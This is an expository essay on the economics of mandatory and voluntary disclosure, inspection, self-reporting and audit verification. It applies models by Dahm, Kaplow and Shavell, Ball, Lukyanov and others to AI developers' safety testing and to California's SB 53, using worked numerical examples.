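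With a duty to report, a test raises the firm's average earnings from 0.09 to 0.13. That gain of 0.04 doesn't cover the cost of the test, so the firm doesn't test and customers learn nothing. Without the duty, the firm tests no matter how customers interpret silence. If they assume a silent firm hasn't tested, the firm can hide a bad result and still earn 0.09, so testing raises its average earnings to 0.17. If they assume a silent firm is hiding a bad result, an untested firm earns only 0.01, so testing is still worthwhile. Since every firm tests, only those with bad results stay silent, and customers end up fully informed. Customers are 0.02 better off than under the duty, and the firm is 0.01 worse off.

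In Polinsky and Shavell's full model, the cost of testing varies between firms, so some silent firms haven't tested and others are hiding bad results. Compulsory reporting then has advantages, because customers see the bad results of firms that test and no longer suspect untested firms of hiding them. Either compulsory or voluntary reporting can be better overall, and Polinsky and Shavell found no simple condition that determines which.

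### Adding an inspector

Those models take it for granted that firms obey the duty. Dahm, González and Porteiro (2018), in *The Enforcement of Mandatory Disclosure Rules*, model the inspections and fines that make firms obey, and give the confidence effect its name. Their game has four steps:

1. A firm's product is good with probability q and harmful otherwise. The firm decides in secret whether to run a test, which reveals the truth with probability x and is otherwise inconclusive.
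2. The firm publishes the result or says nothing. As in the earlier models, it cannot fake a result, and outsiders cannot tell why it is silent.
3. If the firm is silent, an inspector examines the product. The inspector detects a harmful product with probability ρ and never condemns a good one. On finding harm, the inspector announces it, looks up the firm's own test result and imposes a fine F if the firm had hidden it.
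4. Outsiders update their estimate of the chance that the product is good, and the firm's profit depends on that estimate.

Suspicion of hidden results lowers outsiders' opinion of a silent firm, while the confidence effect raises it. If a firm hides a bad result and the inspector misses the harm, the firm earns a profit that depends on that opinion. If the inspector finds the harm, which happens with probability ρ, the firm earns nothing and pays a fine F. The firm therefore reports honestly when (1 − ρ) times the profit from silence is no more than ρF.

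Suppose an AI model is equally likely to be safe or harmful, and a test is conclusive half the time. The developer's profit is the square of outsiders' estimate of the probability that the model is safe, so it earns 1 if the model is proven safe, 0 if it is proven harmful and 0.25 if outsiders think the two are equally likely. The cost of testing below refers to the price of a fully conclusive test, and a test that is conclusive half the time costs half as much.

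With no duty to report and no inspector, a developer that tests publishes only proof of safety. Of every four developers that test, one publishes, one hides proof of harm, and two have inconclusive results. Only one of the three silent developers has a safe model, so outsiders give a silent developer a one-in-three chance of being safe, which earns it a payoff of 1/9. A developer that skips the test also gets 1/9. One that tests gets 1 a quarter of the time and 1/9 otherwise, for an average of 1/3. The test adds 2/9, so the developer runs it if the cost is below 4/9, or 0.444.

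Now suppose developers are certain to report their results honestly, but no inspector examines the model. Silence then means only that the developer has no conclusive result, so a silent developer earns 0.25. A developer that tests gets 1 a quarter of the time, 0 a quarter of the time and 0.25 otherwise, which averages 0.375. The test adds 0.125, so the developer runs it only if it costs less than that.

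Finally, suppose honesty depends on an inspector who detects half of all harmful models. If the inspector has found nothing, a silent developer has a two-in-three chance of being safe, which earns it 4/9. Without a test, the developer avoids exposure three-quarters of the time, so it earns 1/3 on average. Testing raises that average to 5/12, a gain of only 1/12, so the limit on the test's cost falls to 0.167. A fine of at least 4/9 is enough to secure honest reports, because a developer that hides proof of harm is equally likely to earn 4/9 or pay the fine.

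The drop from 0.444 to 0.25 occurs because developers can no longer hide their results. The confidence effect accounts for the rest of the decline, because a developer that hasn't tested now looks better than it did.

Weak enforcement discourages testing without making the developer report honestly. With the same inspector and a fine of 0.2, the developer hides every bad result, but the limit falls from 0.444 to 0.325. For fines between 1/4 and 4/9, the developer sometimes reports bad results.

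Better detection can also make an adequate fine inadequate, because it raises the profit from hiding successfully. Dahm and colleagues give an example in which profit equals the cube of perceived quality, a product has a one-in-five chance of being good, and a test is conclusive a fifth of the time. The fine needed for honest reporting rises from about 0.037 when the inspector detects half of harmful products to about 0.043 when the inspector detects 80%. Franke and Simons found detection the more effective tool against concealment, but their result may not carry over to firms whose profits rise steeply with reputation.

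### Fewer tests, but perhaps more evidence

Dahm and colleagues assume that every firm has the same cost of testing. If developers' testing costs in the worked example are instead spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, the three regimes compare as follows, with all figures given as shares of all developers.

| | Voluntary disclosure | Guaranteed honest reporting | Inspector and sufficient fine |
|---|---|---|---|
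| Run the test | 87% | 50% | 33% |
| Publish proof of safety | 21.7% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Publish proof of harm | 0% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Exposed by the inspector | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| Quality known to outsiders | 21.7% | 25% | 37.5% |

In this example, testing and the publication of good results both fall by more than half once the inspector arrives. Outsiders still know the quality of more models than before, mainly because of what the inspector finds. Compulsory reporting therefore discourages testing but increases total evidence. If costs clustered between 0.25 and 0.4, a reporting duty alone would stop all testing and outsiders would learn nothing.

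Hidden test results also have some value, because developers can still fix the problems they find. Under voluntary disclosure, 21.7% of developers have proof that their model is harmful and don't disclose it. Under guaranteed reporting, only 12.5% ever learn that they have a problem. A regulator that cares about safety effort as well as published evidence would count this difference against the reporting duty.

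### What the developer stands to gain

The effect of a reporting duty on testing depends largely on how profit rises with reputation. If profit equals outsiders' estimate of safety, a developer in the example runs the test at any cost below 0.333 when disclosure is voluntary. With guaranteed reporting, the limit is zero. A developer that tests then earns 1 a quarter of the time, 0 a quarter of the time and 0.5 otherwise. This averages 0.5, which is what it would earn without testing, so it loses money on average by paying for a test.

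Whatever the prior and the test, outsiders who reason correctly are right on average, so honest reports can spread their opinions out but can't raise the average opinion. A developer therefore gains from honest testing only if it earns more on average when opinions are spread out. In Dahm and colleagues' model, this happens exactly when a product with probability q of being good earns less than q times the profit of a product that is certainly good. For example, if profit equals q squared, a product with an even chance of being good earns 0.25, which is less than 0.5, half the profit of a certainly good product. If profit instead rose quickly with q and then leveled off, a developer would pay to avoid an honest test.

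Suppose a developer can release its model, and earn 1, only if outsiders give the model at least some minimum chance of being safe. Otherwise it earns nothing. The prior and test are the same as before. If the minimum is 0.7, the developer can't release without proof of safety. It has nothing to lose from bad news, so it will pay up to 0.5 for a test whether or not it must report the result. If the minimum is 0.4 and reporting is guaranteed, the developer can release without evidence, and a test could only prevent release. A rule that requires proof before release would therefore preserve the incentive to test much better than one that only requires developers to report what they know.

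An inspector can remove a developer's need to test. If outsiders require at least a 0.6 probability that a model is safe, but assign only 0.5 when the developer discloses nothing, the developer needs a test to prove safety. When an inspector who detects half of harmful models finds no harm, that probability rises to 0.667, and the developer no longer needs the test.

Dahm and colleagues give an example in which this does considerable harm. A product is good with probability 0.4, and the firm can run a free test that is conclusive 60% of the time. A customer will buy if she thinks the chance of a good product is at least 0.51. When an inspector detects 34% of harmful products and the fine is slightly too low to ensure honest reporting, the customer suspects concealment and insists on proof, so the firm tests. The total gain to the firm and the customer is 722. When the inspector detects 36%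 and the fine is high enough, the customer will buy from a firm that reports nothing, so the firm stops testing. The total gain falls to about 440. The firm's profit more than triples, but the customer's expected gain almost disappears because she now often buys a harmful product. Dahm and colleagues conclude that the best policy sometimes leaves a few results concealed.

It is hard to say which case describes AI. Dahm and colleagues suggest that steeply rising rewards are realistic for medicines, citing research in which the most successful tenth of new drugs produced 52% of the total value. Those returns reflect many things besides proven safety. An AI developer that customers already trust, and that can release without anyone's permission, is probably closer to the case where developers gain little from testing. A less trusted developer selling to hospitals or banks may need proof of safety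 to sell anything.

### Hidden tests and open ones

A legislature can require developers to disclose which tests they ran as well as what they found. Wong, Yang and Zhukov (2024) model both requirements in *Optimal Disclosure Mandate in Supply Chains*, where a firm investigates whether its suppliers harm people or the environment. The more the firm spends, the more likely it is to obtain conclusive evidence. Its market value falls in proportion to the harm that outsiders expect. The policymaker decides whether outsiders see the spending and whether the firm must publish what it finds.

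A firm that starts out ignorant investigates only if its spending on investigation is hidden and disclosure is voluntary. Outsiders then expect it to investigate and suspect the worst if it publishes nothing, which gives it a reason to investigate. If they can see that the firm spent nothing, they know it isn't hiding any findings. If publication is compulsory, they know a silent firm has nothing to publish. On these assumptions, requiring firms to reveal their spending or publish their findings leaves outsiders with no evidence.

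The complete collapse depends on value falling in direct proportion to expected harm. With squared profit in the worked example, a developer runs the test at costs up to 0.167 if testing is visible and disclosure is voluntary. The limit is 0.25 if the developer must publish, whether or not testing is visible. It is still highest, at 0.444, when testing is hidden and disclosure is voluntary.

Wong and colleagues find the opposite ranking when the firm already knows how much harm its suppliers do and only needs evidence to prove it. If spending on an investigation is visible and publication is compulsory, outsiders can then infer the full extent of the harm from the spending, because a firm with clean suppliers is more willing to pay for findings that will favor it. If publication were voluntary, a firm with bad suppliers could spend just as much and hide the findings.

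Frontier developers usually know a good deal about how often their models make coding errors but may know very little about a hazard that nobody has studied. Mandatory disclosure is therefore likely to discourage testing most for unfamiliar hazards, where tests are needed most.

The advantage of hidden testing also disappears if a firm without test results can prove how much it spent on testing, because it will then spend nothing and prove that. A developer would struggle to prove on its own that nobody ran a test, but a regulator might do it for the developer. Polinsky and Shavell point out that a state, unlike a private auditor, can compel testimony under oath and issue subpoenas. If a regulator used such powers and announced that a developer had no results, it would remove the suspicion that the developer was hiding them, which had given it a reason to test.

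### Tests that developers need anyway

All of these models leave out a common reason for testing, which is that engineers need the results to make the product work. Suppose that, in the worked example, a fully conclusive test is worth 0.3 to the developer's engineers. The highest cost at which the developer will test under inspection then rises from 0.167 to 0.467, and a test costing 0.4 goes ahead under all three regimes. Without the engineering value, the same test goes ahead only under voluntary disclosure.

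A reporting duty therefore mainly discourages tests whose results a developer wouldn't otherwise use. Developers can improve a coding assistant by testing whether it deletes files by mistake. Tests of whether a model could help someone make a pathogen are more at risk because they mostly concern harm to strangers, although a developer may still want the results for designing safeguards. The duty may also lead developers to put less effort into elicitation, the work of drawing out what a model can do, and this wouldn't show up in the number of tests they run.

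Liability gives developers another reason to test. Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product causes, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell prove that voluntary and compulsory disclosure then lead to the same outcome. Customers expect full compensation, so they don't care about the risk and the firm gains nothing by hiding it. The firm still wants to know the risk so it can set its price. If customers can also take precautions, the firm wants to tell them bad news, because their precautions reduce the damages it pays.

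A negligence rule, under which a firm pays only if it took too little care, doesn't help in their model. Firms take just enough care to avoid paying, customers bear the remaining harm, and the original problem returns. Strict liability has the same limits as Grossman's guarantees, since it works only if the harm can be traced and the firm can afford to pay for it. Some of the dangers that worry AI regulators most meet neither condition, so liability is likely to support testing for ordinary failures better than for catastrophic ones.

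Dahm and colleagues don't try to estimate how much testing a reporting duty would prevent. That is an empirical question, and they call for studies of particular disclosure rules.

### When the inspector runs the test

A regulator that can test models itself depends less on what developers choose to find out. The inspector in Dahm and colleagues' model does its own testing, and the table above shows how much of the evidence can come from those tests. If the inspector examined only a developer's files, outsiders would learn nothing about untested models from honest reporting. The confidence effect would disappear, and the limit on the cost of testing in the example would be 0.25 rather than 0.167.

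The inspector could announce good findings as well as bad ones. An inspector equally good at recognizing safe and harmful models produces no confidence effect, as Dahm and colleagues note. But developers in the example test even less, because they have a fair chance of getting proof of safety for free. The limit falls to 0.125, and with costs spread between 0 and 0.5, only a quarter of developers test. Outsiders still know the quality of 56% of models, more than under any regime in the table. Losing developers' own tests matters little there because the inspector tests as well as they do.

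A government inspector who gets a few weeks with the finished model may miss problems the developer would have found. The developer built the model, can train special versions of it for a test, and knows which results looked strange during training. If developers stop testing because the government is doing it, a weak inspection could replace a stronger one.

Official testing can also displace testing by other outsiders. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, model firms that test rivals' products hoping to get them blocked from sale. They find that a regulator's tests crowd out these tests and can reduce firms' efforts to comply. Leaving the testing to competitors, with the regulator only verifying the violations they report, works well in industries with a moderate number of competitors that have strong brands and high quality. Frontier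 AI may be such an industry, and rivals can already test many models on sale. But they can't easily test models that a developer uses only internally, so the regulator would have to test those itself or order the developer to do so, as drug and chemical regulators do.

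## The case that access draws out more voluntary evidence

Mandatory access can also lead developers to volunteer more safety evidence. A developer that expects an inspector to find a problem may decide to report it first. When an inspector has checked some of a developer's records, people may believe its other claims more readily, which gives it a reason to publish them. Official information can also change how much outsiders rely on their own research, which changes what a strong developer can expect them to think if it says nothing. These mechanisms work separately, but all of them weaken if developers doubt that anyone will inspect them.

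### Reporting a problem before someone finds it

In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) study people who may break a rule and then decide whether to report it. Anyone who reports pays a reduced penalty r and is not examined. An authority examines each of the others with probability p, and anyone it catches pays the full penalty s. A rule-breaker who cares only about the average penalty therefore reports when r is no more than p times s.

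Suppose the penalty for breaking a safety rule is 100, reduced to 30 for developers that report themselves. If the regulator catches 10% of rule-breakers that stay silent, the expected penalty for silence is only 10, so a developer stays silent. If new inspection powers raise the chance of detection to 40%, the expected penalty for silence rises to 40 and the developer reports. With these penalties, reporting becomes the better choice once the chance of detection exceeds 30%.

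The regulator could instead leave detection at 10% and cut the reduced penalty to 10. In general, the discount for reporting must be at least s(1 − p), which is 90 when detection is 10% but only 60 when it is 40%. A regulator that rarely catches anyone must therefore waive nearly all of the penalty to get reports. These reports are voluntary wherever the law forbids the conduct but doesn't require anyone to report it, and the reduced penalty is then a safe harbor.

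Kaplow and Shavell recommend setting the reduced penalty r equal to ps. The expected penalty for breaking the rule is then the same as it would be without the safe harbor, so people break it no more often, but the authority has fewer people to examine. If 200 of 1,000 developers have broken the rule and report it, a 40% inspection rate means 320 inspections instead of 400. A reduced penalty of 30 is lower than necessary at that rate, because the regulator could inspect only 30% of silent developers and still receive every report.

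A developer might confess to something minor in order to keep inspectors away from something serious. Kaplow and Shavell's solution is to keep inspecting people who admit minor offenses, though less often than those who admit nothing. Suppose nobody can pay more than 100 in total, and the reduced penalties are 40 for a serious breach and 10 for a minor one. Their formula has the regulator inspect 40% of developers that report nothing, a third of those that report a minor breach and none of those that report a serious one. A developer hiding a serious breach behind a minor report pays 10 at once and has a one-in-three chance of paying another 90. That averages 40, so it gains nothing from the trick. (A real AI regulator would want to examine the serious cases too, in order to learn from them.)

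An inspection uncovers a problem only if the inspector recognizes it. If inspectors visit 40% of silent developers but miss half of the breaches, the average penalty for silence is 20 and the developer in the example doesn't report. An inspector who can read the developer's internal test logs should miss fewer, because the developer's engineers have already done much of the searching.

Sometimes the authority knows that someone caused harm but doesn't know who. One confession then ends the investigation, and Kaplow and Shavell advise offering a large penalty discount for confessing at the start, then shrinking it as investigators gather evidence. Under this scheme, if a cyberattack used an unidentified AI model, a developer that recognized its own model in the traces would gain the most by coming forward on the first day.

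Kaplow and Shavell give several reasons why many people stay silent anyway. The discount may be too small, which they think is common. People may underestimate the penalty or not know they broke a rule. Some also know that the authority is unlikely to catch them in particular. A developer that uses a model only internally could easily be in that position, even if the average chance of detection is high.

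For AI developers, the fine may also be a small part of the cost. Suppose bad publicity costs a developer 50 whether it reports a breach or an inspector exposes it. Reporting now costs 80, while staying silent with a 40% chance of being caught costs an average of 0.4 × 150, or 60. The developer therefore stays silent unless the chance of being caught exceeds 53%. A regulator could avoid this by keeping the report confidential, but then the public would learn nothing from it.

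Fear of discovery also encourages disclosure only where discovery could lead to a penalty. A developer that has broken no rule faces no fine for withholding a poor test result. This fear can therefore draw out reports of breaches and badly handled incidents, but probably very little of the ordinary test evidence that developers put in system cards.

### Claims that nobody can check yet

The disclosure models in earlier sections assume that a developer can't forge its evidence, but much of what managers and developers know isn't backed by evidence of that kind. For example, a manager's forecast of next year's earnings may be honest or invented, and investors can't tell which when they hear it. If managers face no penalty for exaggerating, they all do it, investors ignore their forecasts, and making an honest one is a waste of effort.

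In 2001 the accounting scholar Ray Ball proposed that auditors can solve this problem without examining the forecast. A year later the company publishes its actual earnings, and an independent auditor checks them. A manager who exaggerated then has to explain why earnings fell short, so managers forecast more honestly and investors take the forecasts more seriously. This is the confirmation effect. When an independent party verifies some facts, related claims become believable and therefore worth making.

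Suppose half of all developers have safe models and half have risky ones, and outsiders value each developer at their estimate of the chance that its model is safe. With no later check, developers with risky models claim to be safe as readily as the others, so the claim is uninformative and outsiders value every developer at 0.5. Now suppose an auditor eventually exposes a false claim with some probability, and a developer loses 2 if exposed. If that probability is 60%, a false claim that outsiders believe gains the developer 1 but loses it 1.2 on average, leaving it worse off. Outsiders can therefore trust the claim, and a developer with a safe model can raise its value from 0.5 to 1 by making it. If the probability is only 20%, a false claim that outsiders believe gains 1 and loses 0.4 on average, so outsiders can't take the claim at face value.

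Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar tested this idea on company accounts in *Audited Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure as Complements* (2010). Their data covered 51,284 firm-years (a firm-year is one company in one year) from 2000 to 2007, according to London Business School's *The best information for investing*. They used audit fees to measure how thoroughly auditors verified the accounts, and managers' forecasts of earnings per share to measure voluntary disclosure. For 27,088 firm-years starting in 2001, they also examined how the stock market reacted to the forecasts.

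Companies that paid more for audits published more forecasts and more specific ones, and investors reacted more strongly to them. In the published version, Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar (2012) also report that the forecasts were timelier and more accurate. Additional tests suggested that the risk of lawsuits didn't explain the pattern.

The link between audit spending and forecasts may not be causal, because companies choose how much to spend on auditing. A company that values openness may both buy a thorough audit and publish many forecasts. The forecasts may also affect the fees. Krishnan, Pevzner and Sengupta (2012), in *How do auditors view managers' disclosure strategy?*, find that companies that forecast more often and more precisely pay higher audit fees. This would also happen if auditors charged more for clients under pressure to hit a published target. Fees are also an uncertain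 measure of verification. Moon, Shipman and colleagues (2018), in *Do Clients Get What They Pay For?*, describe earlier research as mixed on whether more expensive audits are better.

Ball and colleagues tried to solve the first problem with two-stage least squares, a statistical method meant to isolate the part of audit spending that doesn't depend on a company's disclosure decisions. The method works only if the variables used to predict audit spending have no connection to forecasting except through that spending, which is hard to establish.

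A better test would use a change in audit quality that companies did not choose. The collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen in 2002 provided one, because its clients had to find new auditors or leave the stock exchange. In *Complementarity between Audited Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure*, Frankel, Kalay and colleagues (2017) cite research that the new auditors were about four times as likely to reveal fraud at former Andersen clients as at other companies, which suggests that these clients faced closer scrutiny. Frankel and colleagues then compared the change in these clients' forecasts with the change at other companies.

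Former Andersen clients published more forecasts relative to the other companies, by 13.0% of the sample average. Precision also rose by 14.1% of its average, on a scale that scores an exact figure as 4, a range as 3 and no forecast as 0. Share prices responded more to the forecasts, and bad news seems to have come out sooner. Most of the change in forecasting occurred at older companies, which probably found it hardest to leave a weak auditor voluntarily. These figures come from a draft, but Frankel and colleagues also report an increase in forecasting in the published version.

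This is much better evidence that stricter checking causes more voluntary disclosure, though it isn't conclusive. Former Andersen clients had reputations to repair, and earlier research had found that they increased their disclosure soon after the accounting scandal at Enron, another Andersen client. Frankel and colleagues answer that this earlier increase falls in their "before" period, so it can't explain a further increase after the switch. But companies may keep trying to repair their reputations for longer than a year.

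An AI safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, contains both kinds of claim. A developer might report that a model failed 88% of the tasks in a biology test and that its safeguards blocked 97% of attempted misuse in a trial. An inspector can check both figures against the logs. The developer may also conclude that real attackers wouldn't do much better than the testers did, but readers have to rely on the developer's judgment for that.

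If an inspector confirms that the logs match the published figures, readers have more reason to think that the developer is honest about the rest. The match is weaker evidence that the developer is right, because an honest developer can badly misjudge attackers. Readers impressed by accurate figures may give the developer's final judgment more credit than it deserves.

Ball and colleagues warn against extending their results to non-financial disclosures. Actual earnings directly confirm an earnings forecast, and few other disclosures have such a clear outcome. Some AI claims do, such as a developer's prediction of its next model's score on a hacking test, or of how long a new safeguard will last before someone breaks it. An inspector could check these within months. The claim that a model can't help anyone build a biological weapon may never be confirmed, since years without an attack could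 also mean that few people tried. The confirmation effect is therefore likely to be strongest for short-term predictions and weakest for claims about the catastrophic risks that inspectors were given powers to investigate.

The effect also requires the regulator to share its findings with others. If it confirms a developer's figures but keeps the result confidential, only the regulator's own opinion of the developer improves.

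### When outsiders do their own research

In the basic disclosure game, outsiders know nothing about a silent firm except that it is silent, but real investors do their own research. *Disclosing to informed traders* (Banerjee, Marinovic and Smith, 2021) models a company whose many investors each have some imprecise private information about its value. They trade on this information, so the share price partly reflects the company's true value even when the manager is silent. The manager may have verifiable evidence and can choose whether to publish it, possibly at a cost.

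Official information usually reduces voluntary disclosure in such models, because it leaves investors less uncertain, so they penalize a company less for staying silent. Banerjee and colleagues find two ways it can also increase disclosure.

The first, which they call the substitution channel, matters when disclosure is costly. Suppose a company is worth 0.9 and publishing would cost it 0.25, leaving it with 0.65. Investors think silent companies are worth 0.5 on average, but their own research moves this company's price halfway from 0.5 to its true value. The company stays silent because it would then be priced at 0.7. If investors get better official information, they trade less on their own research. If the price now moves only 30% of the way, the company would be priced at 0.62 if it stayed silent, so it publishes.

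The usual effect may cancel this out. If the same official information raises the general opinion of silent companies from 0.5 to 0.55, the company gets 0.655 by staying silent, so it again discloses nothing. These numbers are invented and leave out most of the model. Banerjee and colleagues find that the substitution channel is stronger when disclosure costs are high and investors' private information is precise. When costs are high, the companies undecided about publishing are very good ones, and they lose most when the price stops reflecting their true value.

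The other channel matters when investors don't know whether the manager has any evidence. A silent company might then be excellent but have no evidence to publish. Anyone who bets against its shares risks a large loss, so the price has to rise further to attract sellers than it has to fall to attract buyers. As a result, silent companies can be overpriced on average. Precise official information reduces the overpricing, which makes silence less attractive and leads more managers to publish.

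Banerjee and colleagues expect official information to displace voluntary disclosure where disclosure costs are low and everyone assumes that managers have information. They say these situations are easy to recognize because companies already publish informative reports voluntarily. They expect official information to draw out more disclosure where disclosure costs are high or where outsiders doubt that a manager has anything to report. For AI, this suggests that official information is more likely to displace a flagship model's standard test results than to displace evidence about unfamiliar hazards or about models used only inside a company.

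That application is uncertain. The overpricing channel has no clear counterpart outside the stock market, since a hospital choosing an AI model can't bet against a silent developer. The substitution channel has a better one, because independent researchers and large customers test released models themselves, and a strong developer can rely on them to discover its quality. If they test less once a government institute publishes its own evaluations, the developer has more reason to publish. But outsiders then lose some independent research, and the developer's additional evidence may not make up for it.

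A simpler route may matter more for AI. In an earlier draft, Banerjee and colleagues cite work by Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer on outside parties, such as analysts, who tend to have information when the company does. Disclosure by an outside party can lead the company to disclose more, perhaps because it makes "we have no results" harder to believe. In the base example, a developer has no result with probability 0.25 and publishes any result above 0.33. If a regulator announced which tests developers had run, without the results, and outsiders then put the probability of having no result at 0.04, the threshold would fall to 0.17, and developers with results between 0.17 and 0.33 would start to publish.

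### "Trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, makes the most developed policy argument for combining voluntary evidence with access. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published the report, which is about implementing SB 53, California's 2025 frontier AI transparency law, in November 2026.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues start from what they call an evidence dilemma. AI changes so quickly that a government that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. They see SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma by producing more evidence for later policy, through an approach that "combines flexibility with independent accountability". The law relies on frontier companies, which hold much of the technical expertise, to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it. It also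 lets government bodies verify the companies' claims about the risks and how well their practices work.

The argument is about total evidence, so it doesn't by itself show that developers will volunteer more. The confirmation effect gives one reason they might. A careful developer gains little from describing its precautions if a careless one can publish the same description. Once an official can check both, the careful developer has a reason to give details that the careless one can't match. Letting companies design their own practices also helps, because the details worth giving differ between companies and no legislator could list them all in advance.

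Verification could also lead developers to publish vaguer safety plans if they expect inspectors to hold them to those plans. Former Andersen clients made their forecasts more precise under closer scrutiny, but investors pay attention to precise forecasts. It is less clear who rewards a precise safety plan, though large customers and insurers might if they read it.

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues say California still needs to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem, make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. Several people involved in the report have since moved to organizations with a direct interest in the outcome. One writer joined California's Office of Emergency Services, another joined Anthropic, and an adviser joined OpenAI. Their experience may make the advice more practical, but they aren't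 disinterested judges of whether the companies deserve trust.

The admission about the evaluation ecosystem matters most here. If the state can't yet carry out much verification, developers will eventually notice.

### An inspector who doesn't come

The probability of detection in Kaplow and Shavell's condition for reporting is the developer's own estimate. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (Lukyanov, 2026) models how a firm forms that estimate when it can't see the inspector's resources. A constrained inspector audits at a fixed low rate, while a functioning one can choose between a moderate and a high rate. The firm either always complies or breaks the rules when doing so benefits it. Both sides see whether an audit takes place in each period, and their relationship ends if an audit finds a violation.

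Lukyanov assumes that a constrained inspector audits less often than even a functioning one making little effort. Each period without an audit therefore makes the firm more confident that the inspector is constrained. In one example from the paper, a constrained inspector audits 2% of the time and a functioning one at full effort audits 80% of the time. The firm initially thinks both types are equally likely, so it puts the chance of an audit at 41% if it expects a functioning inspector to make full effort. After one period without an audit, it puts the chance that the inspector is constrained at 83%, and its estimate of the chance of an audit falls to 15%. After a second, that estimate falls to 5%.

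In this example, a firm gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 if caught, and an audit catches 90% of violations. A firm that ignored the future would violate whenever it thought the chance of an audit was below 22%, so one missed audit is enough to make it violate. A firm that cares about the future may comply for longer, because getting caught would end its chance of later gains.

The functioning inspector knows that violations are likely and may be trying as hard as it can throughout, but in any given period it may still fail to complete an audit, perhaps because it can't get the information it needs. The firm sees only that it wasn't audited. Lukyanov calls this combination of full effort, violation and low expected enforcement a capacity trap.

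Lukyanov's model doesn't include self-reporting, but the earlier penalties of 100 and 30 show how such beliefs would affect a firm's decision to report. At an expected audit rate of 41%, with 90% detection, the expected penalty for silence is 37, which is more than 30, so the firm reports. After one missed audit, the expected penalty falls to 14 and the firm stays silent, even though the law, the penalties and the inspector's effort haven't changed.

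One completed audit can reverse much of this, even if it finds nothing. In the same example, an audit after the first missed period cuts the probability that the inspector is constrained from 83% to 11% and raises the expected audit rate to 71%. A regulator that counted only violations found would therefore undervalue inspections that find no problem.

Lukyanov also compares inspectors with the same average audit rate. If the constrained rate rises from 2% to 10% and the highest rate falls from 80% to 72%, the firm still sees a 41% chance of an audit at first, but after a missed audit it sees a 25% chance instead of 15%. The increase is enough to deter the firm that ignores the future, but not enough to bring in reports at a reduced penalty of 30. A regulator with a limited budget may therefore do better to guarantee a few inspections every year than to prepare for many in good years.

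The model gives a reason for concern but not a forecast, because Lukyanov offers no data and proves only that certain conditions are sufficient for the trap. The proof guarantees the trap after 61 missed audits in a row if a firm values the next period half as much as the present one, and after 575 if it values the next period 90% as much. The trap could begin much earlier, but the model doesn't establish when.

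Developers can also learn about a regulator's capacity from missed audits only if a well-resourced regulator would have audited more often. If a regulator announces that it will inspect two developers a year by lottery, and does so, a developer that isn't drawn learns nothing about the regulator's capacity. If a regulator says it will inspect only after a serious incident, developers likewise learn nothing from the lack of inspections in years without one, but they do learn something the first time a serious incident passes without an inspection.

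An unused power may do more harm if the public doesn't know it is unused. A developer knows whether an inspector has visited, but its customers usually don't. Suppose that, in the base example, customers believe a regulator perfectly enforces a duty to report results below 0.2, while developers know that it enforces nothing. Customers then value a silent developer at 0.424, although silent developers are worth only 0.34 on average. Because only developers with results above 0.424 publish, 58% of informed developers do so, compared with 67% if the law didn't exist, and nobody files a compulsory report. Customers could correct their mistake if the regulator published how many inspections it completed, including those that found nothing.

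## First dividing point: whether inspection repeats what the firm already knows

When an inspector examines a developer and publishes its findings, the effect on voluntary disclosure depends partly on whether the developer already knew about them. If inspectors often uncover results that developers are hiding, silence looks less suspicious, because an inspector would probably have found any hidden results. If inspectors mostly discover things that developers had missed, silence looks more suspicious, because developers that really had no results leave the silent group once the findings are published, and those that remain are more likely to be hiding something.

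Frenkel, Guttman and Kremer (2020), in *The effect of exogenous information on voluntary disclosure and market quality*, work this out in the model where outsiders can't tell whether a firm has a result. They add a third party that may discover the result and always publishes what it discovers. Their main example is a financial analyst, but they say that regulators, journalists and competitors would have a similar effect. It doesn't matter whether the third party moves before or after the firm, because once it has published the result, the firm's own disclosure adds nothing. (The order does matter in Quigley and Walther's bank model, where publishing costs money and the regulator's test is imprecise.)

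### Who leaves the silent pool

In the base example, 25 of every 100 developers have no result, and the rest publish any result above 0.333. The earlier threshold formula, √p/(1 + √p), still applies when there is an inspector if p is the share without a result among developers the inspector has not exposed.

Suppose the inspector finds only half of the results that developers hold. That leaves 25 developers with no result and 37.5 with a result the inspector missed, so p is 25/62.5, or 0.4, and the threshold rises to 0.387. Now suppose the inspector instead discovers only the quality of half the developers that have no result. That leaves 12.5 without a result and 75 with one, so p is 0.143 and the threshold falls to 0.274. An inspector that finds half of each kind of information leaves p at 0.25 and the threshold at 0.333. The table shows the consequences. All the figures come from the invented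 base example, not from data.

| | No inspector | Finds half of what developers know | Finds half of what they don't know | Finds half of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary threshold | 0.333 | 0.387 | 0.274 | 0.333 |
| Informed developers who volunteer | 67% | 61% | 73% | 67% |
| All developers whose quality outsiders know | 50% | 60% | 67% | 75% |
| Average error | 0.111 | 0.094 | 0.066 | 0.056 |

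Frenkel and colleagues prove that a firm discloses less than it would without a third party if the third party is more likely to find nothing when the firm has no result than when it has one. An inspector that finds the quality of 80% of developers that have a result and 60% of those that don't misses 20% of the first group and 40% of the second. That two-to-one ratio puts the threshold at 0.387, the same as for the inspector that found half of the known results and nothing else. Outsiders still end up knowing the quality of 84% of developers with the better inspector, compared with 60% with the other.

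Each of these inspectors increases the total evidence. Frenkel and colleagues prove that, in their model, more discovery by a third party always makes outsiders' valuations more accurate, even when it leads firms to disclose less. As with a duty to report bad results, the developers that stop volunteering evidence are ones that outsiders already judge almost correctly. However, firms in this model can't choose whether to look for information, so the result doesn't cover the loss of testing in Dahm and colleagues' model.

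### Reading files and running tests

An AI inspector can learn about a model by reading the developer's records or by testing the model itself. Frenkel and colleagues give an example with the same structure, in which an analyst has one source outside the firm and one inside it that leaks. The outside source is equally likely to provide information whether or not the manager has any, but a leak is possible only if the manager does. Only the leaks affect the manager's threshold for disclosure.

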